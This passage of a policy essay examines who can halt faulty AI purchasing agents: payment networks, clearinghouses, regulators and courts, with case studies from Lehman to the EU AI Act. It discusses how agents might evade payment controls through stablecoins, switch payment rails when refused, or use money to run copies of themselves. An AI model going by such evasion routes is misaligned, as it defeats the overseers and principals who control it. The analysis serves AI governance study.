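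The best way for a payment network or processor to stop the faulty purchasing agent is to cancel its token. The agent can then no longer pay with that card, but the manufacturer's staff and any other agents with their own tokens still can. If an agent pays with an employee's login, the network or processor can't block its payments without also blocking the employee's.

The instruction could take effect even sooner. If the manufacturer had approved at most 20 orders a day, worth $4,000 in total, the agent would have reached the limit in 40 seconds, and the firm would have lost $4,000 instead of $1.44 million. This works only if somebody has set a numerical limit, because the network can't check a $200 charge against an instruction to keep the stockroom full.

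Some agent companies connect to Visa through a go-between that holds one ID for all of them. If Visa cancelled that ID to stop one company, it would stop the others too. However, the go-between must identify the company behind each request, so Visa could presumably refuse one company's requests without refusing the others'.

### When the bank mistakes an agent for a thief

Many agents still pay outside these systems, by using a customer's stored card on an ordinary website. Banks often block these payments by accident. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, explains how this happens with 3-D Secure, the standard check that an online shopper is the cardholder. The issuer's software examines up to 150 pieces of data about the device and the person using it. An agent in a data center has an unusual internet address, doesn't type and never touches a screen.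 The software flags this as suspicious and requires a one-time code, which the agent can't receive, so the payment fails.

Card rules also have no obvious place for a payment that an agent makes while the cardholder is away. They distinguish payments the cardholder makes, in person or online, from those a merchant takes with permission given earlier, such as a monthly subscription. When an agent buys filters from a shop it found overnight, the cardholder isn't there to make the payment, and the shop has no earlier permission to take it. FBT Gibbons notes that approval rates vary with how strictly each issuer applies its checks.

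Merchants are cautious too, since they usually bear the loss from a disputed payment. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, predicted that they would keep using fraud and bot controls that block agents until the industry agreed on how to prove that the cardholder had authorized an agent's purchase.

All these are wrongful halts whenever the agent is doing what its owner wants. The checks also stop the wrong agents. The manufacturer's agent might pass every check because it has an approved card and a long record of normal purchases, while a new but sound agent fails. In June 2026, Visa announced a signal that would help issuers judge how far to trust a token, based on how it was issued and how it has behaved (Visa, 2026). This should help sound agents, but it would help against a sudden fault only if the signal showed lower trust within minutes of the agent's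 behavior changing.

### Payments that can be taken back

The money in a card payment moves some time after the issuer approves the payment, which can be reversed even after the money moves. If the cardholder disputes the payment successfully, the issuer takes the money back from the merchant through the acquirer, a process called a chargeback. Visa handled 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, according to The Paypers' *Visa launches six dispute resolution tools for merchants and issuers*.

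If the manufacturer won chargebacks on all 7,200 orders that its agent placed in four hours, the sellers would bear the loss even though they had filled valid orders. They could also lose the ability to take cards because, as Goodwin notes, processors and acquirers may penalize or drop merchants with too many chargebacks. A payment company could therefore cut off an innocent seller because of a fault in one buyer's agent.

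Other payments are hard to reverse. A bank can seldom recover a wire transfer without the cooperation of the recipient's bank. FBT Gibbons notes that payments in stablecoins, digital currencies designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar, settle instantly over the x402 protocol and carry no right to a chargeback. Stablecoin issuers can often freeze the coins, but most do so only when a court or the police ask, and a customer whose agent ordered the wrong goods has no standard way to request a freeze.

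A holder has less time to gather evidence when payments can't be reversed. Suppose a payment provider notices the burst of orders and takes ten minutes to reach the manufacturer by phone. Another $60,000 leaves in that time. The manufacturer might recover some of it if the agent pays by card, but not if it pays in stablecoins, so a stablecoin provider would have to refuse payments first and phone afterward. This would stop more agents that were working properly. If an agent can pay both ways, refusing its card may also lead it to switch to stablecoins.

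The networks are also preparing for payments too small and frequent for a person to approve. In June 2026 Mastercard announced Agent Pay for Machines, in which one human request can set off a chain of automatic payments within a fixed budget. In such a chain, the budget is the main means of stopping payments, and a kill-switch holder that relied on human confirmation would be far too slow.

### What the networks require

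Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. The network's core rules now require agent payments to use Visa's token and to follow its specifications for verifying identity, as FBT Gibbons reports. Goodwin lists what the company providing the agent must do:

- register with Visa
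- verify the user's instruction
- enforce limits that match what the user delegated
- keep records of the instruction and of each transaction.

Goodwin adds that following these rules will probably protect a company from Visa's fines, but not from a customer's claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

Visa also offers a Trusted Agent Protocol, which is meant to let approved agents identify themselves to merchants so that merchants can tell them from malicious bots. FBT Gibbons describes three digital signatures, which cover the agent's approval, the customer's identity and the payment details. A purchase beyond the customer's limits fails before it reaches the issuer.

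Mastercard has similar technology but had written less of it into its public rules. CardRates reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay program registers and verifies agents before they can transact on the network, and gives them tokens that let Mastercard track their purchases. At launch, Mastercard promised customers full control over what an agent may buy and said that issuers and merchants would be able to recognize agents' payments. But FBT Gibbons found in April 2026 that Mastercard's published transaction rules did not mention agents. Mastercard's general rulebook provides for charges against companies that break its standards, and for a review of those charges. The review is for banks and other members of the network. An agent company would presumably have to look in its own contract to learn when Mastercard might remove it.

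American Express has gone further than either on liability. On 14 April 2026 it announced that it would cover mistaken purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describe this as a future service for US cardholders. It covers a purchase only if the agent sent American Express an instruction authenticated by the cardholder and the purchase departed from that instruction. The cardholder must first try to return the goods, if possible. American Express may reject claims based on subjective instructions, such as a request for the "best" product. It may also suspend or limit agents' purchases at any time.

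Those last two terms make sense together because a company that pays for agents' mistakes has good reason to want a switch. The SEC made a similar argument for giving stock market controls to the broker. The power is still very broad, since the published terms don't specify grounds for using it or a notice period.

### Denton's proposal

Denton, who works on payments operations at the Bank of England, notes that his views are not necessarily the Bank's. He argues that governments have mostly looked at the computing power needed to train models, but much of what a trained model can do depends on the tools people connect it to. Money is one of the most useful of these tools, because an agent could use it to hire people, buy advertising or rent computers to run copies of itself.

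Denton thinks payments are a good place to control agents because they can be counted and because the few firms that carry most of them can see and block them. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call these abilities the "panopticon" and the "chokepoint". Banks and card networks already use them to enforce sanctions and money-laundering law. Denton thinks the controls can work despite evasion if they make bad conduct difficult enough. A regulator could also loosen the controls if fears about agents turned out to be exaggerated.

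He suggests five tools:

- compulsory registration of wallets that agents control
- tighter management of the software connections through which agents reach payment services
- limits on the purpose, number or value of their payments
- systems that flag unusual activity and pass it to someone who can act
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

Only the last is a kill switch. Through the others, its holder would learn which wallets belong to agents and when something was wrong. Denton would consider giving the emergency powers to central banks where financial stability was at stake, and registration to consumer regulators. He also raises the possibility of a new authority.

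Agents could avoid payment networks by using cryptocurrency. Denton replies that most economic activity, such as hiring and procurement, still depends on the regulated financial system, so an agent with cryptocurrency must eventually exchange it for ordinary money. He also expects even decentralized networks to concentrate around a few exchanges and stablecoin issuers. His argument is strong for the purchasing agent, whose suppliers want dollars, but weaker for the agents he seems most worried about. Sellers can offer computing power and data online for stablecoins, so an agent that earned and spent stablecoins might rarely need to exchange them. The issuer could still freeze the agent's wallet, but only after somebody had identified it.

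Identification is the weaker point for ordinary payments too. Denton wants to restrict agents without restricting people's control of their own money, but banks often can't tell whether a person or an agent is making a payment. His proposal would need something like the "Know Your Agent" checks that payment companies are developing, and agents would have to be unable to pay without passing them.

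### Whom payment companies have already cut off

Denton presents financial access as a control that can be withdrawn and restored. Payment companies have withdrawn and restored access for people and businesses for years, with mixed results.

WikiLeaks began publishing secret US diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010. By 7 December, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to it. Senator Joe Lieberman had publicly urged companies to cut their ties with WikiLeaks, and PayPal pointed to a State Department letter that called WikiLeaks' activities illegal. The companies relied on their own terms against illegal conduct, although no court had found that WikiLeaks broke the law. In January 2011, the US Treasury said it lacked the evidence to impose sanctions on the group. WikiLeaks claimed that the cutoff had cost it 95% of its revenue. The only review that helped it was a contract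 case in Iceland, brought by DataCell, the company that collected its donations. In April 2013, more than two years after the cutoff, Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to reopen the payments.

In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the US Department of Justice investigated banks and processors that served merchants it suspected of fraud, especially payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. The suspicion was sometimes well founded. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina paid $1.2 million to settle allegations that it had ignored signs of fraud by a processor's clients. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published a list of "high-risk" merchants that included lawful gun and tobacco sellers as well as Ponzi schemes. Republicans in Congress accused the government of using signals like this list to make banks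 drop lawful customers. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and in 2017 the Justice Department confirmed that the operation was over. Customers had no hearing before a bank closed their accounts, and a lawsuit by payday lenders against the FDIC was not settled until 2019.

The Pornhub case is the best argument for quick action. On 4 December 2020 the columnist Nicholas Kristof wrote in the *New York Times* that the site was hosting videos of rape and child abuse. Six days later Visa suspended card payments there and Mastercard ended them, saying its own investigation had found illegal material. Within days Pornhub removed millions of videos whose uploaders it had not verified. No court or regulator had managed anything comparable. But performers who sold lawful videos through the site also lost their card income, and they had no way to appeal. Mastercard later required adult sites to verify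 the age and identity of everyone shown.

What happened to the game stores Steam and itch.io is much harder to defend. In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, wrote to the heads of payment companies about games that depicted rape and incest. Steam removed hundreds of titles and banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. Itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, then restored the free ones about a week later. Mastercard denied having evaluated any game or required any restriction. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that processors had cited a Mastercard rule about transactions that could damage the network's brand. Developers could not tell which company had made the decision, so they had nobody to appeal to.

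The US government then pushed in the opposite direction. President Trump's order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, signed on 7 August 2025, directed regulators to find and penalize banks that had refused customers for political or religious reasons, or because they disapproved of a lawful business. It cited Operation Choke Point as an earlier example. It also required regulators to stop criticizing banks over damage to their reputations. In October the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed a rule to make this change. In December the Comptroller's office reported preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted some lawful industries between 2020 and 2023. The proposed rule governed bank examiners, so the card networks' own standards for merchants, which had mattered in the Steam case, did not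 change.

### Why payment companies are easy to press

These companies cut off recipients of money, whereas a kill switch for a faulty agent would cut off a payer. A runaway purchasing agent is also less political than WikiLeaks. But the incentives are similar. Suppose a processor earns $5,000 a year from a small merchant. One letter from a regulator or a week of bad press can cost it more than that, even if the merchant has done nothing illegal, so dropping the merchant makes business sense. An agent company that brings a card network few sales would be in the merchant's position.

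The payment networks' new registries make it easier to pressure the networks into excluding a developer's agents. A government that wanted to exclude a foreign developer would need to persuade only a few companies to remove one name each, and campaigners could ask for the same. Banks that offer their own shopping agents might also look for reasons to distrust competing ones.

Requiring payment companies to prove their suspicions before they act would be a bad rule. Card fraud happens in seconds, and an issuer that had to establish the facts before refusing a $200 charge would pay for most of the fraud. A mistaken refusal does little harm, because the customer can confirm the purchase or use another card. Removing an agent company from a whole network is different, because it could stop thousands of customers' agents at once and the network usually has time to give reasons.

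It would therefore make sense to let issuers refuse charges and suspend tokens on suspicion alone, but for no more than a day unless the issuer reaches the customer. A network that wanted to remove an agent company would have to say who had asked for the removal, give its evidence, and offer a review within days, a procedure that would have helped WikiLeaks considerably. In an emergency, the network could act first and hold the review afterward.

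Rules against debanking make it riskier for a bank to close an account, whether or not its reasons are good. A bank that expects to defend every closure to a regulator may leave an agent running while the bank collects evidence. A customer losing $6,000 a minute may prefer a bank that acts on a guess.

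## Clearing and settlement bodies, and the orderly closing of a failed trader's positions

When a bank refuses an agent's payment, the order stays in place and the seller may go unpaid. Futures and securities markets handle this problem with a clearinghouse, which can bar a trader from new business and still make sure that the trader's existing counterparties get what they agreed. It can do this because it has taken on the trader's obligations, so it may lose money when the trader fails.

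### How a clearinghouse takes on both sides of a trade

Suppose a seller agrees to supply electricity next year at €50 a unit. When the clearinghouse accepts the trade, it replaces the contract with two new ones, buying from the seller at €50 and selling to the buyer at €50. The two traders no longer depend on each other, and the clearinghouse neither gains nor loses when the price changes, as long as both traders meet their obligations. But if the price rises to €60 and the seller fails, the clearinghouse still owes the buyer electricity at €50. It has to buy at €60 and loses €10 a unit.

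Because clearinghouses concentrate this risk in one place, supervisors treat them as systemically important, according to *FI's comments on Nasdaq Clearing's decision today* (2018), a notice from Finansinspektionen, Sweden's financial supervisor.

A clearinghouse protects itself by taking a deposit, called margin, from each member and demanding more when prices move against that member. The deposit mainly covers the risk in the member's whole portfolio, as Norway's regulator, Finanstilsynet, explained in *Nasdaq Clearing AB* (2018). Members also pay into a shared default fund. Traders who are not members clear through a member, which has to complete their trades.

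If a member misses a margin call, the clearinghouse can declare it in default. It then blocks the member's new trades, moves the member's clients to other members, and hedges by making trades that gain if the failed member's positions lose. Finally, it auctions those positions to the surviving members.

### A worked example of who pays

In this invented example, closing a failed member's positions costs $100 million. The clearinghouse draws on four sources of money in a fixed order.

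| Source | Available | Used | Loss still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed member's margin | $60m | $60m | $40m |
| Failed member's share of the default fund | $5m | $5m | $35m |
| Clearinghouse's own capital | $10m | $10m | $25m |
| Other members' shares of the default fund | $50m | $25m | $0 |

The surviving members lose half of what they paid in. A member that contributed $4 million loses $2 million and then has to replace it. If the loss had been $150 million, the fund would have run out with $25 million still uncovered, and the clearinghouse would have had to ask the survivors for more.

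The order in which parties bear losses affects how carefully each one behaves. A member that takes large risks loses its own money first. The clearinghouse pays before the innocent members do, so it has a reason to collect enough margin.

### Lehman Brothers at LCH.Clearnet, 2008

When the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in the night before 15 September 2008, the London clearinghouse LCH.Clearnet had to deal with Lehman's futures, shares, bonds and interest rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange one stream of interest payments for another. The swaps comprised 66,390 trades with a notional value of $9 trillion, according to LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008). The two sides calculate interest on the notional value, but the amount at risk was far smaller.

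The journalist Natasha de Terán (2008) reconstructed the week for *Financial News*, largely from interviews with LCH.Clearnet's executives. The evidence that morning was mixed, since Lehman had met its margin calls at the clearinghouse's Paris arm. By 9:15, however, Lehman was clearly unlikely to pay in London, and LCH.Clearnet declared two Lehman companies in default. It cut off trading for Lehman and its customers and shut down Lehman's payment systems. By 9:40, six traders on loan from member banks had begun to hedge the swaps.

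The customers' positions were harder to deal with. LCH.Clearnet meant to separate them from Lehman's own and move them to other members, but Lehman had mixed some of them together. Lehman's traders didn't answer their phones. On Monday night the clearinghouse got piles of coded printouts instead of the digital files it needed, and it could identify the customers only on Tuesday, with help from Lehman's American broker, which was still operating. These problems delayed the work by about 36 hours, and the transfers began in earnest on Wednesday. Chief executive Roger Liddell said that if the clearinghouse had not had a wide spread of business whose margin it could manage together, it would have had to close everything at once and leave many clients without their hedges.

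LCH.Clearnet auctioned the futures portfolios from Thursday and the swaps between 24 September and 3 October. Lehman's margin covered all the losses, so LCH.Clearnet did not use its default fund. Cutting off access took minutes, but closing the positions took almost three weeks. LCH.Clearnet could take that long because it had hedged the largest risks on the first morning. Its members had also agreed beforehand to lend traders and bid in the auctions, and had rehearsed both.

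### A power trader at Nasdaq Clearing, 2018

Einar Aas, a Norwegian electricity trader, was a direct member of Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden. Many clearinghouses don't admit individuals, but Aas was wealthy and experienced, and had been Norway's largest taxpayer in 2016. He held a large position that would lose money if the gap between German and Nordic power prices widened.

On Monday 10 September 2018 the gap widened by €5.56. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and Nasdaq had set margin to cover a change of about €4, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). Nasdaq called for more margin that day, and Aas couldn't pay in full. Nasdaq declared him in default at 8:20 the next morning and invited four members to bid for his portfolio in a closed auction.

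The loss exceeded Aas's margin and his contribution to the default fund by €114 million. Nasdaq (2018) announced that week that it had paid the first €7 million from its own capital and taken the other €107 million from its members' contributions. This used up about two-thirds of the commodities default fund. Each of the 166 members in that market had to replace about 68% of its earlier contribution within days. The power company Statkraft had to pay €5 million, according to its *EUR 5m to default fund* (2018).

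Aas had met every margin call in the previous week and stayed within the regulator's position limits. His portfolio accounted for less than 5% of the margin in Nasdaq's commodities business. But margin measures the expected risk of a position, and his position was so large that few others could take it over. In FIA's *Deconstructing a Default* (2018), an account of a derivatives industry conference, the head of another clearinghouse said it would have charged enough extra margin for the position's size to cover the loss.

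The supervisor put part of the blame on Nasdaq, which called the price move a "Black Swan". It found that the clearinghouse's financial and operational requirements for members were too low and that a miscalculation had made its margin calls too small, according to Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing receives warning and administrative fine of MSEK 300* (2021). A court later cut the fine from 300 million to 250 million kronor, and the case ended in 2023, according to Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*.

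Nasdaq's own capital covered about 6% of the €114 million. The clearinghouse then put 200 million kronor (about €19 million) of new capital ahead of its members' money for 90 days, and Nasdaq Clearing (2018) later kept its first-loss capital at that level until further notice. Clearinghouses resist putting up much more of their own capital. An executive at Eurex Clearing told the conference that first-loss capital equal to 10% of the default fund would cost his firm two years of profits. Members might reply that a clearinghouse with little of its own capital at risk will compete for business by asking for less margin, and a Citigroup executive complained that some clearinghouses were doing so.

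### Robinhood and the NSCC, 28 January 2021

A clearinghouse can also cause a halt without ordering one. In January 2021, customers of the American broker Robinhood were buying GameStop and other stocks popular on social media. US share trades then took two days to settle, and the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) guaranteed them until then. The NSCC's parent company, DTCC (2021), told Congress that members are responsible for completing their customers' trades. If Robinhood failed before paying for its customers' purchases, the NSCC would be left with shares that might have collapsed in price.

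House Financial Services Committee staff reconstructed the morning of 28 January from messages and interviews. At 5:11 Robinhood received an automated notice that it needed $3.7 billion on deposit. It had about $700 million there and had until 10:00 to find the rest. Robinhood had prepared for a core charge of about $1.4 billion but had not modelled an additional $2.2 billion premium, which the NSCC charges members whose risks are large relative to their capital.

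By early morning Robinhood's executives had decided to let customers sell certain stocks but not buy them, because sales reduced what the broker would owe and purchases increased it. They also asked the NSCC for relief, but the decision was the NSCC's. Its risk staff recommended waiving the premium for every firm that faced it, because they feared that charging it could destabilize the market. At 9:11, 19 minutes before the market opened, a new notice cut Robinhood's premium to zero, and the broker sent the remaining $734 million. Robinhood kept the restrictions because it still needed more capital to resume normal trading, and it was seeking $3.5 billion by that weekend.

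Nobody at the NSCC had told Robinhood to stop its customers buying. Robinhood told NSCC staff about its decision on a call at about 8:15, and the official who approved the waiver said he learned of it from Bloomberg. Customers who had done nothing wrong could not buy, and a halt that stops only buyers is likely to push the price down. The value of GameStop shares held by Robinhood's customers fell from a peak of $2.6 billion before the restrictions to $1.2 billion the next day. The committee's staff concluded that the restrictions and outages at several brokers had put pressure on prices, but they could not have separated this effect from the end of a speculative frenzy.

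The NSCC waived $9.7 billion in premiums for six firms that day because several of them might have failed at once. Its alternative was to "cease to act" for them, which means taking over a member's positions and selling them, as it did with Lehman in 2008. That could have forced losses onto other members during a panic. So the NSCC was least able to use its strongest power when its members were taking the most risk. Over about two years it had applied 78% of such premiums in full, but most of those it waived entirely fell in two periods of turmoil. Robinhood's president had told colleagues that the firm was too big for the NSCC to shut down.

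### How a clearinghouse would stop the purchasing agent

A clearinghouse needs to know only whether a member can still pay, not whether a trade is a mistake. That would help with the manufacturer's faulty agent, whose orders look valid one by one. Suppose the manufacturer's suppliers allow 30 days for payment, and a clearinghouse guarantees the orders and requires margin of 40% of the unpaid amount. If the manufacturer has deposited $40,000, the agent can place orders worth $100,000. It reaches that limit after 500 orders, in just under 17 minutes, and the clearinghouse refuses to guarantee any more until the manufacturer deposits more money. Without a limit, the agent spent $1.44 million in four hours.

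The suppliers that have already accepted orders still get paid. Other halts on the agent's path leave somebody with an unpaid bill or a parcel to take back, but here the manufacturer pays for its own fault. It would probably prefer to cancel the orders, but a clearinghouse wouldn't help it do that. Clearing protects everyone else from the manufacturer's mistake, but protects the manufacturer only by limiting the size of that mistake, and not even that if its treasury software pays margin calls automatically.

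### Who would join, and what they would post

Gong points out that in regulated finance a software agent cannot become a counterparty without account opening, identity and money-laundering checks, and an agreement on liability. So the member would have to be the principal, or a larger company that sponsors many principals. If principals joined directly, the Aas case could recur among thousands of small firms that nobody else supervises. A sponsor would be in Robinhood's position, because one customer's runaway agent could use up the sponsor's collateral, and the sponsor might then stop every customer's agent.

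Gong notes that software-controlled wallets can already trade without such checks in decentralized finance, where programs on a blockchain handle trades. But a clearinghouse cannot count on an anonymous wallet to answer a margin call, so the wallet would have to deposit all its collateral at the start.

The margin needed depends on what the clearinghouse would lose by replacing the failed member. If industrial filters resell for 60% of their price, a 40% deposit covers the loss. Futures need far less because other members will buy the same contract at close to the market price. A half-finished translation of the manufacturer's manuals might be worth nothing to anyone else, so the deposit would have to be 100%, which amounts to the customer paying in advance.

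A clearinghouse could not easily auction a failed agent's unfinished services as it would futures contracts, which are the same whoever holds them. The replacement agent may need confidential files and the customer's consent, and may have to redo the work. The clearinghouse could refund the customer instead, but then it would be an insurer. Standard hours of computing time and common supplies such as paper are perhaps the best candidates for an auction.

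An auction of a failed trader's positions also needs bidders. Nasdaq found only four suitable bidders for electricity contracts among its 166 members. ICE Clear US, another clearinghouse, can penalize members who refuse to bid by using their default fund contributions before those of other members. A clearinghouse for agents would probably need a similar rule.

### Proposals for bonds and escrow

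Several proposals from 2026 would secure agents' trades in other ways. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) observes that customers who hire an agent mostly pay the fee first and bear the risk that the agent fails. It proposes ARS, an open-source payment standard that fixes the stages of each job. The customer's fee stays locked in escrow until the work is done. Collateral backs the job, and the standard sets out how to file a claim, settle a dispute and reimburse the customer.

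*The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing the courts with smart contracts, blockchain programs that hold money and release it when a condition is met. In its example, one agent hires another to do a computation, and the program pays when it receives a cryptographic proof that the work is complete. The paper's reason is that nobody can sue an agent. But people can usually sue the agent's principal if they can identify it. A program that checks a computation also can't tell whether a box of filters arrived undamaged.

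*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) argues that "payment is not clearing" and that agent markets lack a neutral way to decide whether an agent did what it promised, who is responsible if it didn't, and what should happen to the money. It proposes a reliability score for each output, a published record of reliability, and a clearing function that draws on both. The paper identifies a difference between agents' work and futures. A futures clearinghouse can usually look up the price and calculate what each side owes, but somebody has to judge the quality of an agent's translation. Whoever makes that judgment also decides who gets paid, so it should not be a company that sells agents.

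Reid and colleagues propose that contracts name an arbitrator, the standard of evidence and a cancellation period for large commitments. They acknowledge that this works only at human speed. They also suggest that agents prove cryptographically that they have enough funds without revealing their balance, which would let a seller check that a buyer can pay before accepting its order.

Escrow already gives part of what a clearinghouse offers. If the manufacturer withdraws its agent's authority, the money for earlier orders is still locked for the sellers. The escrow program may be waiting for the stopped agent to confirm delivery, so the contract should name a person who can confirm instead. Escrow also avoids shared losses, but it ties up more money. Unpaid orders worth $200,000 need $200,000 in escrow, while a clearinghouse with a 40% margin would require $80,000 plus a contribution to the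 default fund.

### When the clearinghouse is the weak point

On the morning Lehman failed, building work at LCH.Clearnet's offices caused a flood and two power cuts, but the clearinghouse had back-up facilities where the swap traders could work. A clearinghouse for agents would need back-up at least as good, because if it stopped guaranteeing trades, every agent that relied on it would have to stop trading or trade without protection.

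A clearinghouse can also run out of money. Most large ones must be able to survive the simultaneous failure of their two largest members. This standard fits a market in which members fail for largely separate reasons, but firms that rent the same model may fail together. Suppose a clearinghouse has 100 equal members, each of which would leave $1 million uncovered by margin if it failed, and holds $2 million to cover two such failures. A fault in a shared model then causes 40 members to fail. The remaining $38 million falls on the 60 survivors, or about $630,000 each, if they can pay. Resale prices would probably fall too, because the clearinghouse would be selling 40 firms' goods at once.

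Charging extra margin to members that depend on the same model would help, much as ICE charges extra for a very large position. The clearinghouse would have to know which model each agent runs on and update the charge when a firm switches. It should also raise the charge gradually, because demanding the money from all the model's users on the same morning would leave them facing a sudden demand like the one Robinhood received at 5:11 a.m. on January 28, 2021.

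Closing a member's positions also does more lasting harm than refusing its next order, because the clearinghouse can't easily return positions it has auctioned. The NSCC needs its board's approval to cease to act for a member. An agent market would move too fast to wait for a board's approval before every stop. Software could instead refuse new orders as soon as a member's margin ran out, and people could then take a few hours to decide whether the member had failed or had only missed the margin call because nobody was awake.

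## Regulators and courts as holders of the power to stop

A regulator or court can stop a trader even when it is able to pay its debts, whereas a clearinghouse stops members that cannot pay. Regulators and courts rarely have a kill switch of their own, but they can order a marketplace, bank or model developer to carry out the stop. They therefore depend on what the law lets them demand and on whether the recipient of the order can obey it.

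### Emergency powers in finance and aviation

Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the SEC can halt trading without first hearing the people affected. Congress put a time limit on each form of this power.

| SEC power | What stops | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|
| Trading suspension | Trading in one security, for everyone | 10 business days |
| Emergency order | Whatever practice the order names | 10 business days, or 30 calendar days if the SEC finds that the emergency continues |
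| Market-wide suspension | All trading on an exchange | 90 calendar days, and only if the President does not disapprove |

In the 1970s the SEC got around the ten-day limit by renewing its suspension of one Canadian company's shares for more than a year. An investor sued, and in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. Emergency orders are harder to challenge, because a court can put one on hold only if it finds, after a hearing, that the SEC acted arbitrarily or unlawfully.

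In September 2008 the SEC used an emergency order to ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) in 799 financial companies. Christopher Cox, who chaired the SEC at the time, later said that the ban's costs appeared to outweigh its benefits. Because the order had a time limit, the ban lasted only until 8 October.

A time limit suits a panic, which usually passes, but a software defect doesn't repair itself in ten days, so aviation regulators wait for proof of a repair before they lift a grounding. Perez describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after a second crash and before anyone had established the cause. Aircraft already in the air could complete their flights. The agency lifted the ban in November 2020, but each aircraft still needed the prescribed corrections before it could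 fly again. An order halting a group of trading agents would likewise need a rule for transactions already under way and a test for restarting.

None of these powers covers the manufacturer's purchasing agent, because the SEC can suspend trading in securities but not in goods such as air filters. The Federal Trade Commission, the general consumer regulator, has occasionally acted against software itself. It made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. The commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them, since an outsider can't easily confirm that no copy of a model survives.

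### What a court can stop

Anyone with a legal claim can ask a court to order a stop, whatever goods are being traded. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days. To get a longer order, the applicant must show, among other things, that irreparable harm is likely. Courts usually treat financial losses as reparable because damages can compensate for them, so a seller flooded with mistaken orders would struggle to pass this test.

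Courts can act against unidentified people. In the 2011 Coreflood case, a federal judge let the US government replace the servers that controlled a network of infected computers and answer each computer with a command to stop the malicious program. This is probably the closest a court has come to operating a kill switch. Perez points out that investigators must first find the infrastructure behind such a threat, and that the harm may continue while they look.

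Courts can also block a regulator's halt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second ban with the same effect, and an appeals court held that doing so was not contempt of court. A regulator that suspended every agent built on one model after a single failure would invite the same objection, and might likewise be able to respond with a second suspension.

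### Seven binding rules among forty

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and companies' own frameworks. Only seven contain a binding stopping requirement: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's law on AI and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU and Vietnamese laws and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use. California's law, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

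The survey leaves out rules for older activities in which people now use AI, so it doesn't count the EU regulations that require trading firms and venues to be able to cancel orders. EU law therefore requires a way to stop an agent trading shares, but may not require one for an agent buying filters.

### The European Union's divided stop

The EU AI Act gives private parties the stop button and public authorities powers over whether a system or model stays on the market. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require the provider of such a system to build in a "stop" button or something similar that lets the people assigned to oversee the system halt it in a safe state. Under Article 26(5), if the deployer (the firm using the system) has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider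 or distributor and the national authority.

No public authority may stop a system itself. A national authority can order the operator of a risky system to correct, withdraw or recall it, but may have to allow up to 15 working days for the operator to comply. Perez adds that a company which puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties. The duty to stop the system can then pass to a company less able to stop it than the original developer.

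The Act does not define a safe state. In 2013, a shutdown left a train in an unsafe state near Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters dealing with a blaze on a parked oil train shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Canada and the United States then issued orders on securing trains after they stop. A purchasing agent could also halt in an unsafe state. If it stops after paying a supplier but before recording the payment, it might pay again when it restarts.

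Under Article 93, the European Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as the one the manufacturer rents. The request is effectively binding, because a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The manufacturer's agent is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not buying supplies. So the button and the duty to suspend would probably not apply, and the main power left would be the Commission's power over the whole model. Using it would cut off every other firm that rents the model.

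### Korea and Vietnam

Under Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, but not to prevent financial loss. The developer, provider or user who receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to. But the minister in charge can only recommend that firms build a shutdown function, so a firm might receive a binding request it cannot carry out. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

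Of the laws surveyed, Vietnam's, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, while deployers and users must record and report what happened. A state agency may also require a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act. Whether a run of mistaken purchases would count as a serious incident probably depends on how the authorities interpret the term.

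### What usually stops a harmful system

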